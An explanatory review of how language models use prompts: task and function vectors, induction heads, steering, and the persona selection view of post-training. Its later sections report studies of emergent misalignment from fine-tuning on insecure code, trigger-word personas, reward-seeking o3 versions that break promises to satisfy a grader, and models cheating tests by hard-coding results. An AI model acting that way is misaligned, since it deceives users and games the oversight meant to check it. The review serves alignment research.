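A network can make exactly the same predictions as the Bayes predictor without storing anything that corresponds to a task. Researchers therefore look at what the network computes between the prompt and the answer to find out whether "inferring a task" describes something in the network or only its outputs.

At each token, every layer of a transformer produces a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called an activation. Each layer adds to the activation from the layer before. Part of what it adds comes from attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel, each with its own weights. Researchers can record an activation during one run and insert it into another. They can also add a vector of their own to an activation, which is called activation steering. If either intervention changes the answer,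 the activation helps cause the answer and doesn't merely vary with it.

### Replacing the examples with a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses its examples into a single activation. They used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for which the right answer is "Yellow". They gave the model the examples with an irrelevant last input, such as "Plum", and recorded the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer, which they call the task vector. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector.

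The vector can't contain the answer, because "Corn" did not appear in the first prompt. And since the second prompt has no examples, whatever the model learns about the task has to come from the vector. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
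| Last letter in a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the vector preserved on average about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Some results were much worse. When translating English words into Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 76% with examples and 26% with the vector.

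Hendel and colleagues also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector mostly determined the output, even though the later layers could still attend to the examples.

For simple tasks, then, the network summarizes its examples in a vector that it can apply to any input, and this vector helps cause the answer. But the answers in these tests were only one token long, and the models already knew most of the tasks from pretraining, so the vector only had to indicate which task was wanted. To translate Kalamang, it would have to hold a whole word list. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that complex tasks may require more than one vector.

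High accuracy also doesn't show that the summary is a posterior, because on unambiguous tasks a vector that encoded only the most likely task would do just as well. An ambiguous example could distinguish the two. "a, b, a → a" fits both "give the first letter" and "give the last letter", so a vector that represented the posterior should make the model divide its probability between "c" and "e" when the next input is "c, d, e".

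### Ten attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar summary to particular attention heads. They ran a model on normal few-shot prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. Next, they shuffled the labels so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the normal prompts. The head's score was the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

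P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the highest average scores across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. These are the average accuracies on six tasks:

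| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only questions that the model answered correctly with ten normal examples, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaced the examples. The vector probably worked better with shuffled examples because these still show the format and the kind of answer to give, which Min and colleagues considered the main use of examples.

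The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a word usually means, adding the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 0.3% to 67.7%. With the French translation vector, it continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". Adding a vector in the late layers had little effect, so the vector seems to start a procedure that later layers carry out. This is close to what Reynolds and McDonell meant by locating a task.

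Some function vectors can be combined like the operations in Hahn and Goyal's theory. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country. GPT-J did so 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% with ten examples. For antonyms, however, the model was right only 7% of the time with a vector built the same way, compared with 25% with examples.

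Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that models learn tasks with similar function vectors along similar trajectories during pretraining. They used these similarities to predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop, without testing models on that task. The predictions explained 68–84% of the variation on average.

How the network builds such a vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule has a similar form, since the posterior log odds of a task are its prior log odds plus a contribution from each independent example. This similarity is only weak evidence that the network applies Bayes' rule, because a plain average of the examples is also a linear combination.

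A single added vector also can't express every rule. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that such vectors can express only rank-one predictors, whose outputs are all multiples of one fixed vector. The paper instead describes the effect of the prompt's examples on each head as a linear transformation plus a shift.

### Copying without inferring a task

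Models can also use a prompt in a much simpler way. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers predict that C comes next. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, the later head, called an induction head, uses this record to attend to C and makes C more probable as the next token.

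Copying works even on random tokens, so it doesn't require the network to identify the kind of text in the prompt. The predictions it produces are compatible with Bayes' rule, because repetition is common in ordinary text and a Bayes predictor would also predict it. But the network can learn from a prompt this way without representing a task.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including those that match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most in-context learning. Their evidence came from 34 transformers. Early in training, induction heads formed at the same time as the models became much better at using context. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced this ability. They described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

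*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over many prompts, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Since some heads do both jobs to some extent, they left the strongest function-vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

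The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues is largely about how to measure in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in log loss between the 50th and 500th token of a text. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as the models got larger. So copying seems to help more with predicting long texts, and function vectors more with few-shot tasks.

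The design of the comparison slightly favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for how they attend to repeated random tokens, so it is not surprising that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot answers. Testing on tasks that weren't used to choose the heads reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Copying can also be essential for some prompts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences when the researchers disabled all the models' induction heads. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

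The two mechanisms seem to be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that later became induction heads. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so small or barely trained models may rely on copying before they develop task representations.

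### One task, different vectors

If a network stored its posterior over tasks in one place, an instruction and a set of examples for the same task should affect the same activations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) by extracting function vectors from instructions, such as a request to give a country's capital. Adding these vectors to prompts without instructions or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

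However, the models mostly used different heads for instructions and examples. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only seven overlapped in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, though for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

Vectors from instructions were also much more effective in post-trained models than in base models. This might help explain why the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested mostly ignored being told a coin's bias but responded to a few flips. If instructions and examples take partly separate routes through the network, their influence on the output need not be proportional to the evidence they provide.

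The format of the examples also affects the function vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended questions were almost at right angles to vectors from multiple-choice questions.

In one test on the largest Llama model, the prompt contained three antonym pairs, two French translations and the word "salty". The model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. A function vector from open-ended antonym questions in English raised that probability by 56 percentage points. A vector from multiple-choice antonym questions instead made an opening bracket 53 points more probable, because the answers to those questions were letters in brackets.

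This isn't in itself a problem for the conditioning account, because format can be part of what the model infers. But Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represented the relation in much the same way in every format, and they call the sum of those heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors from multiple-choice questions still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. But they had hardly any effect when the prompt contained no examples, and they came from almost entirely different heads than function vectors did. The representation that most resembles an abstract task is therefore not the one that mainly drives few-shot answers.

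### A posterior in the activations

The clearest evidence of a posterior inside a network comes from artificial data. In a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, a Bayes predictor must track the probability of each state given the tokens so far. These three probabilities sum to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at a corner and complete uncertainty at the centre. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For some hidden Markov models, the points that can occur form a fractal.

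*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for this pattern in transformers trained only to predict tokens. A linear projection of their final activations closely reproduced the fractal. The activations therefore contained the probability of every state, precisely enough to distinguish similar beliefs.

The researchers found the projection by fitting it to the correct beliefs, so the match alone doesn't show that the network uses this information. The beliefs were also about the current state of one source, whereas few-shot prompts require the model to infer which source produced them. The small models in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* came closer to this kind of inference, since they mixed task vectors roughly in proportion to each task's posterior probability.

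Context can also change how a language model represents the words themselves. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned familiar words to the points of a grid and gave a model long lists in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. With enough context, the activations for the words took on the layout of the grid, which was unrelated to their meanings. A single vector at the end of the prompt would not capture this part of what the model had learned.

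### Steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* combines steering and few-shot prompts in a single formula. The researchers asked models whether they would make various statements. The examples in the prompt gave the answers of a particular persona, such as a psychopath. The researchers computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for answers that didn't match the persona from the average for answers that did.

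Let c be the persona, N the number of examples and m the strength of steering. The formula is

log [P(c | prompt, m) / (1 − P(c | prompt, m))] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds of the persona, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ measures how much evidence an example provides. The number α discounts evidence as examples accumulate. If α is zero, every example adds the same amount, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples. If α is 0.5, a hundred examples count for as much as ten would without the discount.

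The steering term follows from an assumption about how the network represents the persona. Suppose its log odds are a linear function of the activation v, such as w·v plus a constant. Adding m times the steering vector d then raises the log odds by m(w·d), whatever the prompt. Steering and examples should therefore add up in log odds, though not in probability. With a = 2, b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the persona has these probabilities:

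| Examples | No steering | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

One unit of steering makes almost no difference without examples but adds 38 percentage points after 36 examples. A small change in steering can therefore switch the model's behaviour as suddenly as a few more examples can. The persona becomes more probable than not when N reaches

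N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

which is 64, 36 and 16 examples in the three columns.

The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the answers of Llama 3.1 8B for five personas, with up to 128 examples. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit, and the correlation for the switching points was 0.97. Predictions were about as good for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, and for swapped labels on financial news (0.96). The correlation was lower (0.87) for traits the model already tended to express.

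Such correlations are less impressive than they look, because most of the steering strengths left out of the fit lay between strengths included in it, and any S-shaped curve that moves sideways with steering would probably fit well. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, several different curves fitted few-shot results about equally well.

Calling the effect of steering a change of prior is also partly a matter of convention, because the formula would be the same if steering counted as an extra piece of evidence worth a·m. The formula does rule out steering that changes how much each example counts, since γ would then depend on m. The discount on later examples departs from ordinary Bayesian updating and is similar to the discount on old coin flips that Gupta and colleagues found.

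The formula failed under very strong steering. The models' answers approached 50% yes and 50% no, whereas an extreme prior should have made them certain. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. The formula describes average responses over many prompts better than responses to individual prompts.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each persona has one fixed direction. A steering vector computed with an example already in the prompt had a very different direction from one computed without examples, and it had a weaker effect when the two vectors were the same length.

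Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to fine-tuning in *Persona Vectors*. They extracted vectors for traits such as sycophancy and found that system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), examples and fine-tuning all shifted activations along the same vectors. In the formula, a prompt would add evidence for a trait, while fine-tuning would raise b, its prior log odds. This could explain why reckless advice in either the training data or the prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

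Even when a prompt shifts a model's activations along a vector, some of the prompt's effect may come by other routes. To test this, researchers could give a model the examples while preventing its activations from moving along the vector. If the behaviour still changed, the prompt must also be acting by another route. Other routes seem likely, given how differently instructions, examples and formats affect the heads that Davidson and Opiełka studied.

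## Whether conditioning still describes post-trained assistants

The claim that a prompt conditions a model is incomplete until we specify which distribution the prompt conditions. For a base model, this is the distribution of its training text, but an assistant such as ChatGPT no longer predicts that text.

The conditioning account still fits part of post-training. Fine-tuning on example dialogues minimises log loss, so the derivation of the Bayes predictor still applies, with the dialogues as the training text. But training by reward gives the model only scores for its answers, with no text to match.

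### Rewards as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed what distribution a common form of reward training aims for. Let π₀ be the base model's distribution over texts, π the distribution of the model in training, and r(x) the reward for text x. Developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

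J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π*:

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's sequence of states.

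The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Suppose a base model continues "Translate to French: The small dog" with a translation 10% of the time, a story 60% and another exercise 30%. The translation earns a reward of 2 and the others earn nothing:

| Strength of the penalty | Translation | Story | Another exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
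| Base model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| β = 0.5 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| β = 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Stories remain twice as common as exercises throughout, because texts with equal rewards keep their original proportions. If a rule forbids some texts and treats the rest equally, the result is exactly the base distribution conditioned on the text being allowed. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Without a penalty for departing from the base model, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring text, however varied the base model's outputs were.

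In practice, the equivalence can fail. As with the Bayes predictor, a network may be unable to represent π*, or training may not reach it. Hubinger and colleagues add that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from π₀. The proof doesn't cover training that stops early.

The reward is also an imperfect measure of what people want. Korbak and colleagues note that human annotators in two projects agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. They also note that models can exploit the reward model's errors by producing texts it overrates. The exponential magnifies such errors, so with β = 0.1, overrating a text by one point makes it about 22,000 times too probable relative to other texts.

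A more basic limitation is that any distribution π that covers the same texts as π₀ is the optimum for the reward β log(π/π₀). Calling an assistant a reweighted base model therefore predicts nothing unless we specify which texts the reweighting favours.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on earlier accounts of models as simulators of writers. It proposes that a model learns to portray many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training a model to give a certain answer to a request makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, so one can predict the effect of the training by asking what sort of character that would be.

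A stricter thesis is that fine-tuning is conditioning. If z is a character and the training examples pair requests x₁, x₂, … with answers y₁, y₂, …, the model's new prior over characters is

P(z | examples) ∝ P(z) × P(y₁ | x₁, z) × P(y₂ | x₂, z) × …

Each later prompt updates this prior further. Marks and colleagues call the stricter thesis "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

Both versions go beyond Korbak and colleagues' result. Under that result, a model rewarded only for code answers health questions exactly as the base model does when it reaches the optimum π*. But if training examples are evidence about a character, training on code can also change the model's answers about health.

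### From insecure code to broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues found such a change, known as emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user had not asked for. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to the persona selection model, this happens because the flaws are evidence of a malicious writer. The conditioning account explains the effect of reckless advice in a prompt in the same way.

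*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on the paper's own benchmark. The paper also cites a finding that Qwen3-32B showed no broad misalignment after training on insecure code, so the effect is not universal.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the same effect without code, using wrong advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The persona selection model could explain this if obvious errors look like jokes and subtle ones look like deception, but it could have explained the opposite result just as easily, because a subtle error can also look like an honest mistake.

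The small size of the effect is a problem for the stricter thesis. If a malicious writer were only 1% more likely than any other kind to produce each training example, 6,000 independent examples would multiply the odds of malice by about 10²⁶, and the model should assign almost all its probability to a malicious writer. Yet misalignment rose by less than 25 points on each of the three tests above. Either the most probable character misbehaves only some of the time, or fine-tuning shifts the model far less than Bayes' rule requires.

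The model's state before fine-tuning does seem to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning and could predict from them how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The prediction may work because the model has a prior over characters, or simply because some questions are more likely than others to get bad answers.

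### Asking for the bad behaviour

If a flaw in a program is evidence of malice because nobody asked for it, a requested flaw should not be evidence of malice. Suppose a malicious writer puts a flaw in 90% of programs and a decent writer in 5%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the writer is malicious by 18. If the user requests a flaw and both writers comply 90% of the time, a flawed program leaves the odds unchanged. Betley and colleagues had already found that models did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

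Two groups independently developed this into a method called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. On insecure code, a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention flaws or malice did not help.

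Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. It then used Spanish for about 60% of its answers to new questions. When the Spanish training examples came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four instructions requesting such cheating, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Across four settings, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented it better afterwards. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating on tests, 0.57 for agreeing with wrong solutions, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for relying on a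 misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

Their explanation doesn't involve characters. They propose that training closes the gap between what the model does and what the examples show, and that most of this change carries over to prompts without the instruction:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the examples − level the instruction already elicits)

Suppose a model normally cheats 10% of the time, the training examples teach it to cheat 90% of the time, and k = 1. Ordinary training raises the rate by 80 points. If an instruction already makes the model cheat 70% of the time, training with that instruction adds only 20 points, so the model cheats 30% of the time when the instruction is removed.

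This explanation predicts the correlations as well as the persona selection model does, but one result fits neither. None of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. If the model ignored the instructions, they didn't reduce how much training had to change its behaviour, and they didn't make a decent writer more likely to cheat. Perhaps the model learned during training to cheat when it received the instruction.

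Dubiński and colleagues found that training of this kind often ties bad behaviour to cues. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code described as being for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions included a similar reference to teaching. For GPT-4o, the rate with the reference was only 0.3%. Cues also mattered when the insecure code was diluted with harmless data. GPT-4o models trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when they had to format the answer as a Python string.

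Conditioning explains this last result well, because code formatting is evidence that the prompt belongs with the insecure examples. Another experiment is harder to explain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to give its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with an added inoculating instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time. With the instruction, models gave the name nearly every time.

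But they also gave it at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character, although the rates varied widely between training runs. That instruction should make an unexpected character less probable. The shared words apparently mattered more than the meaning. One could say that the models had learned characters whose behavior depends on particular words, but that explanation would fit any pattern of triggers.

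### What survives post-training

Without chat formatting, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem.

The Assistant also seems to draw on characters from pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three post-trained models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average activation for these roles from the average for the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant axis.

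They then steered two base models along axes taken from post-trained models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The steered models wrote more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions that separated roles were nearly identical before and after post-training. However, both versions were processing text that the post-trained one had written.

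Prompts can still move an assistant away from its usual character. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature pushed answers away from the assistant end. Prompts designed to change the character raised the rate of harmful answers from at most 4.5% to between 65% and 89%. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant, which is consistent with the Assistant character having a high prior that a prompt can still outweigh.

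*Whether, Not Which* (2026) cites another similarity in support of the persona selection model. Classifiers could detect emotional content from the activations of base models as well as from those of instruction-tuned ones. This is weaker evidence, because a model could pursue entirely new goals and still represent anger or joy as it did before.

### The coin toss

The most direct evidence that post-trained models are more than predictors comes from an experiment in which Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss. In the message, the user asks Claude to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the user reports the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

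Across 50 variants, the model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to a task it tends to prefer, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

A pure predictor should not do this. The tasks don't affect how the coin lands, and the user, not the Assistant, reports the result. Even complete certainty about the Assistant's character would be no evidence about the coin. A general preference for the word "heads" can't explain the pattern, because the variants also swapped the sides. And if the explanation were that texts usually turn out well in such situations, the base model should have favoured the harmless task too.

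Korbak and colleagues' formula offers one way such a bias could arise. If the reward applied to the whole text, including the user's message, and texts with heads received 4.5β more reward than texts with tails, reweighting would turn even odds into about 90 to 1 for heads. More generally, conditioning on a good outcome raises the probability of chance events that favor it. But post-training targets the Assistant's answers, so the bias would have to spread from those answers to the model's predictions of the user's words.

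Marks and colleagues describe several views of where an assistant's goals come from. They apply all of them to the coin except the router, for which the last column gives the most natural extension:

| View | Where goals come from | Explanation of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only from the characters, which the model simulates neutrally | The Assistant's traits leak into text in other voices |
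| Router | Partly from a simple mechanism that chooses between characters | The mechanism also chooses what kind of user is speaking |
| Independent agent | From the model itself, which plays the Assistant as a role | The model has acquired preferences like the Assistant's |
| Narrative | From the direction of the story as a whole | The model predicts stories that go as the Assistant would like |

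Putting the result of the toss in an automatic log, instead of having the user report it, could help distinguish these views. If the Assistant's traits have leaked into the user's character, the bias may come from a user who would misreport the toss, so it should disappear when the log is used. If the model predicts stories that go well, the bias should remain. An independent agent should show the strongest bias when the result has real consequences, such as when a program will carry out the chosen task.

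Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it was asked to continue instructions for making a biological weapon, even outside a dialogue. Training could have produced this behavior without giving the model goals, by adding something like a filter to an otherwise neutral simulator. Some meaningless inputs also change how assistants behave. Marks and colleagues reply that these inputs corrupt the simulation of the Assistant without ending it.

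### Siding with the grader

Reward training might also teach a model to aim for the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

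| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late version. As training went on, the models also sided more with the grader on neutral questions of coding style, but their choices between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

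The persona selection model is consistent with these results. Many people in the training text write what an examiner wants to read, so reward training may have selected a character who does the same. Such a character would also respond to new information about the grader, as the late version did. But nobody predicted the 68-fold effect from the training text, and the result is weak evidence about released assistants, which go through safety training.

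Critics of the persona selection model object that scaled-up training may distort a character instead of selecting another. Korbak and colleagues' formula allows both. If the base model's answer to a prompt x is a mixture of characters z, the optimum is

π*(y | x) = Σ_z [P(z | x) Z_z / Z] × [P(y | x, z) exp(r/β) / Z_z]

where Z_z is the average of exp(r/β) over that character's answers. The first bracket is the new probability of the character, which is selection. The second is the new distribution of the character's own answers, which is distortion.

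Suppose a careful character has a probability of 20% and answers well 90% of the time, while a careless one has a probability of 80% and answers well 30% of the time. If the reward multiplies the weight of good answers by nine, their overall share rises from 42% to 87%. The careful character's probability rises only to 38%, which by itself would bring the share of good answers to 53%. Most of the improvement comes from the careless character, who now answers well 79% of the time. So even ideal reward training changes how the characters answer as well as how probable each one is, because it conditions on the answer being good rather than on who wrote it.

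A real network may divide the change differently. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing characters because this is simpler than building new goals. They cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches new abilities. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

Researchers could test for distortion by searching for a prompt that makes the early version of o3 behave like the late one. If training only selected a character the early version could already portray, a description or enough examples of that character should reproduce the late version's choices on new tasks, including how it responds to beliefs about the grader. A failed search might only mean that the researchers missed the right prompt, so they would need to show that the same search can find a prompt that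 makes the early version match a model fine-tuned to play a character the early version is known to portray well.

Marks and colleagues expect larger-scale post-training to make assistants less like their base models. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an impression. Researchers could measure any change by repeating the search for a matching prompt at successive stages of training.
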